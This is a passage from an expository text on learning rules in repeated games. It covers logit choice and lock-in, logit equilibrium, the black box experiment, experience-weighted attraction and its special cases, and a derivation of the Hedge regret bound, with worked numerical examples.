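| Noise in choice | λ = 5 | 0.055 | 0.022 |
| Deliberate trials | ε = 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.0025 |
| Spillover | share of 0.05 | 0.040 | 0.019 |

The table shows only what a player gives up by exploring once it has learned the payoffs. Exploring also protects the player if its scores are wrong, and trials have an advantage here. They continue at the same rate however low an action's score has fallen, whereas noise fades when the scores are furthest apart, even if they favor the wrong action.

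### Getting stuck on the worse action

Suppose a learner applies the logit rule to running totals and adds payoffs only to the action it took. Action A always pays 0.9 and B always pays 0.6. Both scores start at 0, and λ = 1. Half of such learners begin with B. Its score rises to 0.6, so they pick B again with probability 0.65. If they keep choosing B, that probability rises to 0.77, then 0.86. After twenty straight rounds of B, the chance of trying A in the next round is about one in 160,000.

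The probability of choosing B in every round for ever is half the product of these probabilities, or about 17 per cent. Other learners settle on B after trying A a few times. Higher sensitivity makes the problem worse. At λ = 5, 47 per cent of learners never leave B and 49 per cent never leave A, so the first random choice nearly always determines which option a learner keeps. A learner stuck on B loses 0.3 in every round, twenty times the average loss from trials at ε = 0.1.

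Under the proportional rule, the player eventually tries the other action again. Under the logit rule, the chance of doing so shrinks geometrically, so the player may never return to it. This happens because the payoffs are positive, the scores are running totals and the choice rule is exponential, and changing any of these changes the outcome. For example, if the experimenter subtracts 1 from every payoff, so that A gives −0.1 and B gives −0.4, taking an action always lowers its score, and the learner keeps returning to the neglected one. This makes the two totals fall at the same rate, which requires four plays of A for each play of B. The learner therefore ends up playing A 80 per cent of the time, although always playing A would give a higher payoff.

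Mertikopoulos and Sandholm describe a standard fix, which is to divide the payoff by the probability of the chosen action. The learner who starts with B then adds 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 to B's score, and the probability of A falls to 0.23. If the learner tries A next, it adds 0.9/0.23, or about 3.9, to A's score, and A takes the lead. An action chosen a quarter as often gets four times the credit each time, so on average each score grows by the action's actual payoff. The learner still has to try A, though, and a long run of B makes that unlikely. Guaranteeing low regret with payoff-only feedback therefore requires a further precaution, such as a minimum probability for every action. The division also fails under the quadratic penalty, which can make a probability exactly zero.

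Scoring each action by its average payoff instead of its total also helps keep a learner from getting stuck on the worse action. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so do the averages, and the logit rule chooses each of two actions with probability at least 1/(1 + exp(λ)). That minimum is about one round in 150 at λ = 5, but only one in 3,000 at λ = 8. Choosing at random in a fraction ε of rounds also frees a learner who uses averages, but not one who uses totals. If A pays 0.9 on average and B pays 0.6, a learner stuck on B at ε = 0.1 chooses A in 5 per cent of rounds, so A's total grows by 0.045 a round while B's grows by 0.57.

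A milder form of lock-in still occurs with averaging when payoffs are random. Suppose player 2 in game 37 plays A half the time, and player 1's scores match the true winning chances, 0.87 for B and 0.71 for A. With a weight of 0.25 on the latest payoff, two unlucky losses with B lower its score from 0.87 to 0.49. At λ = 8, player 1 now picks B, the better action, only 15 per cent of the time. The score stays low until player 1 tries B again, whereas a score that is too high soon falls because the player keeps choosing that action. Such learners therefore drift away from actions with variable payoffs. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that was burned once and then avoided cold stoves too.

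Erev and Roth (2007) report in *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models* that when people see only the payoffs they receive, simple learning models predict a much stronger hot stove effect than people show. People also seem to explore more when exploring is likely to raise their long-run earnings, which takes some foresight that models with a fixed λ or ε lack. When people can also see the payoffs that the other actions would have given, exploration hardly matters and the simple models fit well.

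### The logit equilibrium of game 37

Exploration that never stops also affects the opponent's choices, and so changes where play can settle. A logit equilibrium is a pair of mixed strategies in which each player's probabilities are a logit response to the other's. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the general concept, quantal response equilibrium, in 1995. Bland and Turocy (2024) note in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* that one of its original purposes was to estimate behaviour in games where people depart from Nash equilibrium.

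Let p and q again be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 play A in game 37. From the table of winning chances, A beats B by 0.46q − 0.39 for player 1 and by 0.10 − 0.46p for player 2. A logit equilibrium at λ = 5 therefore satisfies

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−5·(0.46q − 0.39)))

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−5·(0.10 − 0.46p)))

The solution is p = 0.29 and q = 0.46. As a check, substituting q = 0.46 into the first line gives B a lead of 0.18, which at λ = 5 gives A a probability of 0.29. For player 2, facing p = 0.29, B leads by only 0.03, so player 2 chooses A and B with nearly equal probability.

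| Payoff sensitivity λ | Player 1 plays A | Player 2 plays A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.22 | 0.85 |

The Nash equilibrium cannot be a resting point for logit players, because it makes both players indifferent, and an indifferent logit player chooses each action half the time. To play A 85 per cent of the time, as the equilibrium requires, player 2 would need A to pay more than B. The advantage of A is at most 0.10, when player 1 never plays A, and at λ = 5 that supports a probability of at most 0.62. Player 1 has more at stake and stays closer to its Nash probability. At intermediate values of λ, it even plays B more often than at the Nash equilibrium, because player 2 chooses the two actions about equally often, which makes B the better reply.

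The noise slightly favours player 2. Player 1 wins 82.2 per cent of rounds in the logit equilibrium and 83.5 per cent in the Nash equilibrium, a difference of about 26 cents over 500 rounds. Erev and colleagues' nine pairs played A about 30 per cent of the time as player 1 and 52 per cent as player 2, far nearer to the logit equilibrium at λ = 5 than to the Nash equilibrium. The comparison slightly favours the logit equilibrium, because one can choose λ after seeing the data, while the Nash equilibrium has no parameter to adjust. One can test the logit model by doubling the prize. This has the same effect in the model as doubling λ, so play should move to the next row of the table, while the Nash equilibrium does not change.

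With deliberate trials, by contrast, a player with ε = 0.1 can still play A with any overall probability between 0.05 and 0.95 by adjusting its choices in the other rounds. Both Nash probabilities in game 37 lie in that range, so the equilibrium remains available, though learners may not find it. Trials do shift the resting point when the equilibrium requires near-certainty. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, this player cannot defect more than 95 per cent of the time.

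Whether noise is permanent depends on how the learner keeps its scores. If a player sees the payoffs of both actions, 0.9 and 0.6, and adds them up, the gap between the totals grows by 0.3 every round. With λ = 0.1, the share of B, the worse action, is 18 per cent after 50 rounds and 0.25 per cent after 200, and under the quadratic penalty B disappears after 34 rounds. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm show that in this case λ changes the speed of learning but not the resting points. If the player instead gradually forgets past payoffs, the totals stop growing. A player who keeps 95 per cent of each total from round to round ends with totals twenty times the payoffs, so λ = 0.25 on the totals has the same effect as λ = 5 on the payoffs. Coucheney and colleagues found that learners who discount the past in this way can come to rest only at a quantal response equilibrium.

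### Searching inside a black box

All these rules assume some pattern of exploration. *Learning in a black box* (Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues, 2016) examines how people actually explore. Its 236 subjects played a public goods game in groups of four, with new groups every round. Each player received 40 coins a round and could contribute any number of them. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by either 1.6 or 6.4 and split the result equally among the four. Each contributed coin returned 0.4 or 1.6 coins to its contributor, so players earned the most by contributing nothing in the first case and everything in the second.

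Subjects in the black box treatment knew none of this. The instructions said that a mathematical function with a random component would determine how many coins they got back for the coins they put in. They did not know that other people were involved, and saw only their own contribution and payoff in each of 20 rounds. In other treatments, subjects knew the rules and saw the group's contributions, and in some sessions everybody's payoffs. The main results come from the eight sessions in which the black box came first, before subjects could have guessed what it contained.

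| Behaviour in the black box | After payoff rose or held steady | After payoff fell |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the same contribution | 33% | 23% |
| Average size of a change | 9.2 coins | 11.4 coins |
| Standard deviation of changes | 13.6 coins | 15.6 coins |
| Returned to the earlier contribution after trying another | 8% | 21% |
| Next change, after raising the contribution | −1.6 coins | −6.5 coins |
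| Next change, after lowering the contribution | +2.5 coins | +5.5 coins |

When their payoff fell, people searched more often and more widely, and were more likely to undo their last move. The clearest evidence comes from subjects who had kept the same contribution for two rounds, so any change in their payoff came from other people. They were 13 per cent more likely to change their contribution after a fall than after a rise, though the fall gave them no information about their own choice. People also searched less, and in smaller steps, in their second black box than in their first.

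A player who experiments at a fixed rate ε, regardless of payoffs, would search the same way in both columns. A logit learner who averages payoffs would fit the data better. A bad payoff lowers the score of the current action, which prompts a change, and a disappointing trial leaves the old action with the higher score, which prompts a return. But this rule ignores the distance between actions, so it cannot explain why people take larger steps after a fall in payoff or tend to continue in a direction that has raised their payoff. Rules that distinguish rising from falling payoffs come closer. In Peyton Young's trial-and-error rule, for instance, a player usually keeps an action while its payoff holds up, occasionally tries another, and picks at random after a fall. Real subjects changed actions much more often than this, with two thirds changing their contribution even after a steady or rising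 payoff.

The researchers did not fit any of these rules to their data, so the experiment shows which features a model of exploration should have, but not which model fits best. The same features mostly appeared in the treatments with full information, except that success made no significant difference to the next step among informed subjects who had just lowered their contribution. Contributions drifted down from nearly random levels when contributing nothing was best. When contributing everything was best, only some subjects learned to do so, possibly because payoffs varied more.

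A weakness of the design is that its random component comes from other confused people searching, so participants can unwittingly affect what the others learn. Burton-Chellew and West (2022) point out this problem and test a solution in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*. The method matters beyond the study of exploration because cooperation also declines over time in ordinary public goods games. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West compared explanations across 237 such games and concluded that learning from one's own payoffs best explains how fast cooperation declines.

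### When noise pays

Noise in choice can itself be an advantage when the opponent is also learning, not only a way to gain information or a source of mistakes. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2026) studies a model in which payoff sensitivity evolves. In the short run, two players with fixed sensitivities play a game many times. Occasionally, one of them compares its payoff with what the other action would have earned, and switches with the logit probability. In the long run, players who earn more on average leave more offspring, who inherit their sensitivity with small mutations.

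In most prisoner's dilemmas, sensitivity rises without limit. More sensitive learners defect more often and earn more than less sensitive ones, but average payoffs fall as the whole population defects more.

In many snowdrift games, sensitivity to payoffs stops rising at a finite value. Each player in these games would rather leave the work of cooperating to the other, but would sooner do it alone than see nobody do it. In one example, a lone cooperator earns 0.1, a lone defector 1.5, two cooperators 1 each and two defectors nothing. Suppose a noisy player with a sensitivity of 2 is the lone cooperator, facing a sharp player with a sensitivity of 16. Defecting would lower the noisy player's payoff by only 0.1, so when its turn comes it defects with probability 0.45. Both players then earn nothing, and the sharp player, at its next turn, cooperates with probability 0.83. The noisy player now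 has the outcome it prefers. It switches back with a probability of only 0.27, because doing so would lower its payoff by 0.5. Sensitivity in this game evolves to about 5.6 and stays there. The model includes no penalty for careful thinking, so the entire benefit of noise comes from the sharp player's reaction to it.

In some stag hunts, where both players do best by cooperating but cooperating alone is risky, the population splits into a noisy group, whose choices depend only weakly on scores, and a sharp group, whose choices follow scores closely. The noisy players' occasional random cooperation leads the sharp players to cooperate too, and both groups end up better off. The population splits this way only if defecting is the safer choice. When cooperating is safer, sensitivity to scores rises without limit, as it does in most prisoner's dilemmas.

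Couto and colleagues repeated the analysis numerically for four special cases of experience-weighted attraction: stochastic fictitious play, two kinds of reinforcement learning and one further rule. The details varied considerably between rules, but under every rule they found games where λ settles at a finite value, most often games with more than one equilibrium.

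## What learners are assumed to observe

A player that sees only the payoffs it receives has to explore, while one that also sees the payoffs its other actions would have given can learn about those actions without taking them. Learning rules require different amounts of this information, and the amount available to players also varies between experiments.

### Four levels of information

| What player 1 observes in game 37 | What it learns about B when both play A | Rules that become usable |
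|---|---|---|
| Its own payoff | Nothing | Cross's rule, Roth and Erev's model, the averaging rule, Exp3 |
| Its own payoff and player 2's action | Only that B would have met A | Rules that estimate payoffs for each pair of actions |
| The payoffs of both its actions | B would have won with probability 0.82 | Hedge, fictitious play, experience-weighted attraction |
| The whole game, including player 2's payoffs | The same, and that player 2 would have done better with B | Reasoning about what player 2 will do next |

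A player can always ignore information, so any rule that works in one row also works in the rows below it.

Subjects in the black box experiment of Nax and colleagues saw only their own payoffs. This feedback can be very uninformative. In a beauty contest game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player whose number is closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins a prize. Everyone else gets nothing, so losers learn that their number failed but not which number would have won. Exp3 handles this kind of feedback by estimating the missing payoffs. Its regret guarantee is weaker than that of Hedge, which observes the payoff of every action, and the gap widens with the number of actions.

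A player in the second row knows which action it faced but must estimate the payoffs of its other actions. Suppose player 1 has played B against A in 20 earlier rounds and won 16 of them. After a round in which both play A, its best guess is that B would have won with probability 0.80. Keeping such records is easy with four pairs of actions, but with hundreds, most pairs never come up and the player has no records for them.

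*No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games with Correlated Payoffs* (Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2019) proposes a rule called GP-MW for players who see their own payoffs and their opponents' actions. The player assumes that similar combinations of actions give similar payoffs, and fits a smooth payoff function to the payoffs it has received. After each round it uses this function to estimate the payoff each of its actions would have given against the opponents' actual choices. It then updates as in Hedge, using the optimistic end of each estimate, which encourages it to try actions it knows little about. A driver, for example, knows how long their own route took and how busy the other roads were, and can estimate the travel time on the other routes. In tests on ten random games, with 30 actions per player and 200 rounds against an opponent who chose at random, GP-MW had much lower regret than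 a version of Exp3. Hedge, which received the payoffs of all actions without noise, had the lowest regret. GP-MW's advantage over Exp3 depends on similar actions giving similar payoffs.

Players in the third row may see the foregone payoffs on a screen, or calculate them from their own payoff table and the opponent's action. Erev and colleagues' subjects could calculate them, but only as winning chances, because no lottery was drawn for the action not taken. Erev and colleagues defined the payoff a player learns from as the lottery result in their reinforcement model, and as the winning chance for the pair of actions played in their version of stochastic fictitious play.

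The two definitions can move a score in opposite directions. Suppose player 1's scores for A and B are both 0.79, the weight on the latest payoff is 0.25, both players choose A, and player 1 loses. With the reinforcement model, A's score falls to 0.59 and B's stays at 0.79. With fictitious play, A's score rises to 0.815 and B's to 0.798, because A was the better choice against A and player 1 lost by chance.

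These subjects had all the information in the bottom row, because in a constant-sum game one player's payoffs determine the other's. But people don't necessarily use everything they know. Bereby-Meyer and Roth's subjects, for example, knew their partner's choice and still reacted to their own lottery outcomes.

Knowing the whole game helps most before the first round, when there are no payoffs to learn from. In *Behavioural Game Theory*, Camerer, Ho and Chong predict first choices with a model in which players know the game but differ in how many steps of thinking they take. Players who take no steps choose at random, and the rest choose the best reply to a mixture of players who take fewer steps than they do. The number of steps follows a Poisson distribution, whose mean was usually between one and two in their data.

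In game 37, a player 1 who reasons one step expects A half the time and plays B, and a player 2 who reasons one step also plays B. If the mean number of steps is two, a player 2 who reasons two steps believes that a third of its possible opponents choose at random and the rest play B. It therefore expects A one time in six and plays A, which wins 16.8 per cent of the time, compared with 14.5 per cent for B. A learning rule can take its starting scores from this kind of calculation instead of from the players' first choices.

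### The experience-weighted attraction formula

Most learning rules either ignore foregone payoffs or count them fully. In Camerer and Ho (1999), *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, a parameter sets how much they count. The player keeps a score q(k) for each action k, and a single number N, the experience weight, which measures how much past experience the scores contain. After each round it updates both:

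new N = ρ·N + 1

new q(k) = [φ·N·q(k) + d(k)·x(k)] / (new N)

Here x(k) is the payoff that action k gave, or would have given, against the opponent's actual choice. The weight d(k) is 1 for the action taken and δ for every other action. The player then chooses by the logit rule with payoff sensitivity λ.

The formula has two decay rates. The player keeps a share φ of the old scores and a share ρ of the old experience weight. Roth and Erev used φ for the share of a score that the player loses. The remaining parameter, N(0), is the starting experience weight, which works like the strength of the player's initial opinions. To avoid negative payoffs, Camerer and colleagues subtract the lowest possible payoff from every payoff.

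For example, suppose player 1 in game 37 has δ = 0.5, φ = 0.9, ρ = 0.5 and λ = 5. It starts with N = 1 and a score of 0.79 on each action, and counts winning chances as payoffs. In round 1 both players choose A. Player 1's action pays 0.89, and B would have paid 0.82, half of which counts:

new N = 0.5 × 1 + 1 = 1.5

new q(A) = (0.9 × 1 × 0.79 + 0.89) / 1.5 = 1.067

new q(B) = (0.9 × 1 × 0.79 + 0.5 × 0.82) / 1.5 = 0.747

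With a lead of 0.32, player 1 now chooses A with probability 0.83. Suppose that in round 2 it does so, while player 2 switches to B. A pays 0.53, and B would have paid 0.92:

new N = 0.5 × 1.5 + 1 = 1.75

new q(A) = (0.9 × 1.5 × 1.067 + 0.53) / 1.75 = 1.126

new q(B) = (0.9 × 1.5 × 0.747 + 0.5 × 0.92) / 1.75 = 0.839

The probability of A slips to 0.81. B would have been much the better choice in round 2, but half of 0.92 is still less than 0.53, so the round adds more to A's score than to B's. The value of δ makes a large difference here:

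| Weight on foregone payoffs, δ | Probability of A after round 1 | Probability of A after round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.28 |

The parameter δ is the weight a learner gives to the payoffs it would have received from actions it did not choose. With δ = 0, player 1 becomes more likely to choose A after a round in which B would have earned more. With δ = 1, it mostly switches to B. Camerer and Ho's estimates of δ were generally near 0.5.

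Camerer and colleagues suggest that δ reflects the balance between an automatic process that strengthens whatever the player did and a deliberate process of working out whether another action would have done better. On this view, δ should be lower for people under time pressure and for animals with little capacity for deliberation. The formula doesn't depend on this interpretation, and δ may also be low because players have unreliable information about forgone payoffs.

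Foregone payoffs also explain how actions that nobody takes at first can become popular. In the continental divide game, seven players each choose a number from 1 to 14, and each player's payoff depends on its own choice and the group's median. The game has two equilibria in which everyone picks the same number, either 3 or 12. Subjects never chose 1 to 4 in the early rounds but often did later, as some groups moved towards 3. If δ is above 0, the scores of these untried numbers rise as soon as the median starts to fall, whereas a player with δ = 0 adds nothing to the score of a number it has not tried.

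### Totals, averages and the experience weight

The parameter ρ determines whether scores behave like totals or like averages. Repeated updating brings N to 1/(1 − ρ), provided ρ is below 1. From then on, the update simplifies to

new q(k) = φ·q(k) + (1 − ρ)·d(k)·x(k)

If an action always pays x and the player always takes it, its score settles at x·(1 − ρ)/(1 − φ). With φ = 0.9, that is x when ρ = 0.9, 5x when ρ = 0.5, and 10x when ρ = 0. Later work by Camerer and colleagues replaces ρ with κ = 1 − ρ/φ, which is 0 when scores are averages and 1 when they are totals. They compare a low κ to exploring and a high κ to settling on a good action, because with totals the gaps between scores can grow so large that the logit rule almost always picks the same action.

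The simplified update also shows why ρ is hard to estimate. Once N has settled, multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as multiplying λ by that constant. A player with ρ = 0.5 and λ = 5 therefore responds to payoffs in the same way as one with ρ = 0 and λ = 2.5. With ρ = 0.5, N goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 in three rounds, close to its limit of 2, so ρ and λ can be distinguished only from choices in those first few rounds.

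In the long run, the strength of choice depends on λ and the two decay rates together. *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) analyses a slightly simplified version of the formula and measures how irrational a player is by the ratio of memory loss, 1 − φ, to payoff sensitivity.

### The special cases

Setting δ = 0 and ρ = 0 makes the new N equal to 1 after every round. If N also starts at 1, the update becomes

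new q(k) = φ·q(k) + x(k) for the action taken, and φ·q(k) for the others

This is cumulative reinforcement. With φ = 1, it gives the totals in Roth and Erev's basic model, though they used the proportional choice rule instead of the logit rule. With the logit rule, it describes the learner who can get stuck on the worse action forever.

With δ = 1, φ = 1, ρ = 0 and N(0) = 1, the new N is again always 1, and the update is

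new q(k) = q(k) + x(k) for every action

The scores are now the total payoffs that each action would have earned, and the logit rule, which in this case is called Hedge, makes the probability of k proportional to exp(λ × its total). Sessa and colleagues write the update as multiplying each action's weight by exp(−η·(1 − x)), where η is the same as λ. This gives the same probabilities because every action's weight is multiplied by the same factor exp(−η), which cancels out.

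| Rule | δ | φ | ρ | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative reinforcement | 0 | any | 0 | Total realised payoff from the action, with old payoffs discounted if φ is below 1 |
| Average reinforcement | 0 | any | φ | Average over all rounds, counting 0 whenever the player took another action |
| Fictitious play | 1 | 1 | 1 | Expected payoff against the opponent's past frequencies |
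| Weighted fictitious play | 1 | any | φ | The same, with more weight on recent rounds |
| Cournot best response | 1 | 0 | 0 | Payoff against the opponent's latest action |
| Hedge | 1 | 1 | 0 | Total payoff the action would have earned |

*Special cases of experience-weighted attraction, with N(0) = 1 for the two rules that use totals. The belief-based rules are usually paired with a best response or a logit response.*

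Average reinforcement in the table differs from the averaging rule that Erev and colleagues fitted. Their rule leaves an action's score unchanged when the player takes another action, whereas EWA with δ = 0 and ρ = φ shrinks it, as if the action had just paid nothing. Suppose player 1 plays B 70 per cent of the time and player 2 plays A half the time. Player 1's scores for A and B hover around 0.71 and 0.87 under Erev and colleagues' rule, and around 0.21 and 0.61 under EWA, where they also depend on how often player 1 takes each action. No choice of parameters makes EWA reproduce Erev and colleagues' rule, because EWA adds payoffs instead of averaging them when the score of an untaken action is kept constant.

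EWA's limiting cases also include a form of replicator dynamics with finite memory (Pangallo, Sanders and Galla, 2022). Camerer and colleagues draw the possible combinations of δ, φ and κ as a cube, with the familiar rules at its corners and along its edges. Estimates from 20 data sets were scattered around the cube, so no single special case describes how people learn in every game.

### Beliefs and reinforcement can be the same thing

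Fictitious play and reinforcement give identical scores when δ = 1 and ρ = φ, although researchers long treated them as rival theories. In fictitious play, a player forms beliefs about the opponent and calculates which action is best given those beliefs, whereas reinforcement requires no beliefs.

Suppose player 1 keeps a weighted count of each of player 2's past actions, A and B. After each round, player 1 multiplies both counts by φ and adds 1 to the count of the action player 2 just took. The total of the counts therefore follows the same equation as N when ρ = φ. Player 1's belief that player 2 will play A is the count of A divided by N, and the expected payoff of action k is the average of its payoffs against A and B, weighted by these beliefs.

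After the next round, every old count is φ times as large, and one count has gone up by 1. The expected payoff of k thus becomes

new E(k) = [φ·N·E(k) + x(k)] / (φ·N + 1)

where x(k) is what k would have paid against the action just seen. This is the EWA update with δ = 1 and ρ = φ. A player who reinforces every action by the payoff it gave or would have given ends up with the same scores as one who keeps beliefs.

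In game 37, suppose φ = 1 and player 1 starts with one imaginary observation of A and one of B, so N = 2. It expects 0.71 from A and 0.87 from B. When player 2 plays A, the counts become 2 and 1, and the belief in A rises to two thirds:

expected payoff of A = (2/3) × 0.89 + (1/3) × 0.53 = 0.77

expected payoff of B = (2/3) × 0.82 + (1/3) × 0.92 = 0.853

The reinforcement calculation uses no beliefs and gives the same results:

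score of A = (2 × 0.71 + 0.89) / 3 = 0.77

score of B = (2 × 0.87 + 0.82) / 3 = 0.853

If player 2 plays B in the next round, both methods return the scores to 0.71 and 0.87.

The equivalence holds only if some belief could produce the starting scores. In game 37, Erev and colleagues' version of fictitious play gives B a starting score of 0.79, which no belief could produce because B pays player 1 at least 0.82 whatever player 2 does. The mismatch soon fades, because with a weight of 0.25 on the latest payoff, the starting score accounts for less than 6 per cent of B's score after ten rounds.

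Two players may make identical choices even if only one of them thinks about the opponent at all, so researchers cannot tell them apart from choices alone. Researchers can use choice data to test whether players respond to foregone payoffs, by estimating δ, the weight on those payoffs in Camerer and Ho's formula.

Asking players what they believe can change how they play. Camerer and colleagues describe a game in which the row player gets 60 for sure from one action, and either 80 or 10 from the other, depending on the column player's choice. The column player always does better with the choice that gives the row player 80. When row players were not asked about their beliefs, 70 per cent took the sure 60. When they first had to state a belief about the column player, 70 per cent took the other action. A less intrusive method is to hide the payoffs in boxes on a screen and record which boxes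 the subjects open. A subject who never looks at the payoffs of other actions can hardly be learning from them.

Hedge and fictitious play differ only in whether scores are totals or averages. With φ = 1 and no starting opinions, the Hedge score after t rounds is t times the fictitious play score, so Hedge is stochastic fictitious play with a payoff sensitivity that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If A's average payoff has been 0.02 higher than B's over 100 rounds and both learners have λ = 0.5, the Hedge player picks A 73 per cent of the time and the fictitious play learner picks it 50.2 per cent of the time.

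### When players know only some of the foregone payoffs

Many situations fall between payoff-only and full feedback. In the ultimatum game, a proposer who demands 7 out of 10 and gets it knows that demanding 8 would have paid either 8 or nothing, but not whether the responder would have accepted.

Ho, Wang and Camerer (2008), in *Individual Differences in EWA Learning with Partial Payoff Information*, extended EWA to games in which players know only the set of possible foregone payoffs. They tried three ways to fill the gap:

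- The player uses the payoff it received the last time it took that action. If the responder rejected the proposer's last demand of 8, the foregone payoff counts as 0.
- The player somehow guesses the true foregone payoff. If the responder would have accepted 8, it counts as 8.
- The player averages the payoffs that are still possible given what happened. With 8 and 0 both possible, it counts as 4.

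All three improved the predictions of EWA, including the second, which assumes players had knowledge they could not have had. The improvement therefore shows that people respond to some estimate of the payoffs they missed, but it does not show how they form that estimate.

The researchers also estimated the parameters separately for each player. Players fell into two groups, and neither group matched traditional reinforcement or belief learning. Studies that fit one set of parameters to everybody may therefore get values between the two groups that describe nobody. Camerer and colleagues also cite a finding by Nathaniel Wilcox that differences between players bias the estimate of δ downward in games with mixed equilibria, which may be one reason why low values often fit those games well.

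Players can also infer foregone payoffs from the structure of the game. A player who believes that payoffs rise steadily between their own choice and the best choice will strengthen the actions in that direction, even without knowing any exact payoff. Camerer and colleagues note that this resembles direction learning, a separate theory in which players move towards what would have been the best reply. Copying a successful player in similar circumstances can work the same way, since that player's success suggests what the copied action would have earned, though Camerer and colleagues add that this is probably not the whole explanation of imitation.

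Wu and Bayer (2015), in *Learning from inferred foregone payoffs*, study games in which players receive little information. They argue that learning models for such games have mostly ignored what players can infer from their own actions and payoffs, and that this can seriously weaken predictions when there are many actions. A player then tries only a few, and a model that updates only those predicts little about the rest. Wu and Bayer's method uses players' inferences and beliefs after each round to fill in the payoffs of actions the players did not take.

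### Self-tuning EWA

Critics objected that EWA has too many free parameters. Besides the starting scores, a researcher has to estimate δ, φ, ρ, λ and N(0), and a formula with that many parameters can fit past data well without explaining much. The best values also differ between games, so EWA can't predict play in a new game until someone chooses them. Ho, Camerer and Chong (2007) responded in *Self-tuning experience weighted attraction learning in games* by fixing some parameters and replacing others with functions of the player's own experience, which leaves only λ to estimate.

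The most important function replaces φ. A player should rely on old experience when the opponent is behaving as before and discard it when the opponent has changed. In the version in Camerer and colleagues' chapter, the player compares two sets of frequencies, the opponent's choices over the whole game and the opponent's latest choice. The surprise index S is the sum of the squared differences between the two, and

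φ = 1 − S/2

If the opponent has always made the same choice, S is 0 and φ is 1, so the player keeps everything it has learned. If the opponent instead makes the same choice nine times and a new one in round 10, the two choices have overall frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1 and latest-round frequencies of 0 and 1. S is then 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62, and φ drops to 0.19. The same switch in round 2 would have given φ = 0.75, because one earlier round is not enough to establish a habit.

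In games with mixed equilibria, opponents should vary their choices, so a single change is not a sign of a new strategy. The player therefore compares how often the opponent has chosen each action overall with how often the opponent chose it in the last W rounds, where W is the number of actions a player uses in equilibrium. In game 37, W is 2. If player 2 plays A nine times and then B, the last two rounds split evenly and φ is 0.84, whereas it would be 0.19 if only the last round were compared. If player 2 plays B again in round 11, φ falls to 0.33. Because φ would otherwise be too high in the first rounds, when players learn quickly, the model starts it at 0.5 and gradually blends in the calculated values.

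The other two functions are simpler. The weight on foregone payoffs is δ = φ/W, so in game 37 it never exceeds 0.5, and it falls to 0.17 after player 2's second B. The player therefore relies more on its own realised payoffs when the opponent's behaviour is changing, which the researchers liken to animals freezing when in danger. For κ, they apply a Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality, to how often the player has chosen each action. A player who concentrates on a few actions has a high κ and becomes more locked in to them.

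Because the parameters change during play, a learner can switch from one rule to another. In a game with a pure equilibrium, W is 1. As the opponent's play stabilizes, φ and δ approach 1, and if κ is 0, the learner's rule approaches fictitious play.

The 2007 version uses a different function for δ, which can reverse this switch. A foregone payoff counts in full if it is at least as high as the payoff the player received, and otherwise not at all. After both players choose A in game 37, player 1 ignores the 0.82 it would have won with B. After it plays A against B, it counts the foregone 0.92 in full. Once players settle on a pure equilibrium, no other action would have paid more, so they stop responding to foregone payoffs and the rule becomes average reinforcement.

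Self-tuning EWA has only one parameter to estimate, but the researchers also chose its functions. Some readers suspected that they had tried different functions until the model fit the seven games in their study. The researchers then announced at conferences in 2001 that they would analyse any data sent to them by the end of that year, and they received three data sets. On the first one they analysed, from a beauty contest, self-tuning EWA did somewhat worse than belief learning and much better than reinforcement. The results were similar on their own beauty contest data.

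To calculate the window W, one has to know the game's equilibrium, which normally requires both players' payoffs. A researcher has these, but a subject who sees only its own payoffs, even including all the foregone ones, does not. For such subjects, the chapter's model assumes more information than its learning formula uses.

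## Which rules guarantee low regret

Hedge, the special case of experience-weighted attraction that sums the payoffs every action would have given, keeps regret low against any opponent. Exp3 does the same for a player that sees only the payoff of the action it chose. Most of the rules that economists and psychologists fitted to people's choices have no such guarantee, although their formulas often differ from Hedge or Exp3 by a single term.

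### The bound for Hedge

Suppose a game has K actions and lasts T rounds, and every payoff lies between 0 and 1. A Hedge player gives each action the weight exp(η × its total payoff so far), where the step size η corresponds to the payoff sensitivity λ. The player picks action k with probability p(k), its share of the total weight W. All payoff totals start at 0, so W starts at K.

The proof follows the growth of W. After a round in which the actions pay x(k), W grows by the factor

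new W / old W = Σ p(k)·exp(η·x(k))

A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, puts the logarithm of this factor at no more than η·m + η²/8, where m = Σ p(k)·x(k) is the player's expected payoff in that round. Adding up all the rounds gives

ln(final W) ≤ ln K + η·(Hedge's total expected payoff) + η²T/8

The final W is also at least as large as the weight of the best single action, so

ln(final W) ≥ η·(total payoff of the best action)

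Putting the two lines together and dividing by η gives the bound:

regret ≤ ln K/η + ηT/8

The argument makes no assumption about where the payoffs come from. An opponent may choose them maliciously after watching every earlier round.

Hartline explains the role of the step by comparing two extreme sequences of payoffs. With two actions, these sequences reproduce the two terms of the bound. If A always yields 1 and B always yields 0, the player loses whatever probability it still gives to B, and these losses add up to about ln 2/η. If instead A yields 1 in odd rounds and B yields 1 in even rounds, the player starts each even round with the probability of A about η/4 above one half, although A yields nothing in that round. It loses about η/4 every two rounds, or ηT/8 over T rounds. A larger step therefore shortens the slow start but makes the player overreact to noise.

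The bound is lowest at η = √(8 ln K/T), where it equals √(T ln K/2). Game 37 has two actions and 500 rounds, so the best step size is about 0.105 and the regret is at most 13.2. One unit of payoff is one prize of 4 cents, so a player 1 who uses Hedge ends the session at most 53 cents behind the best single action, which earns around $17.

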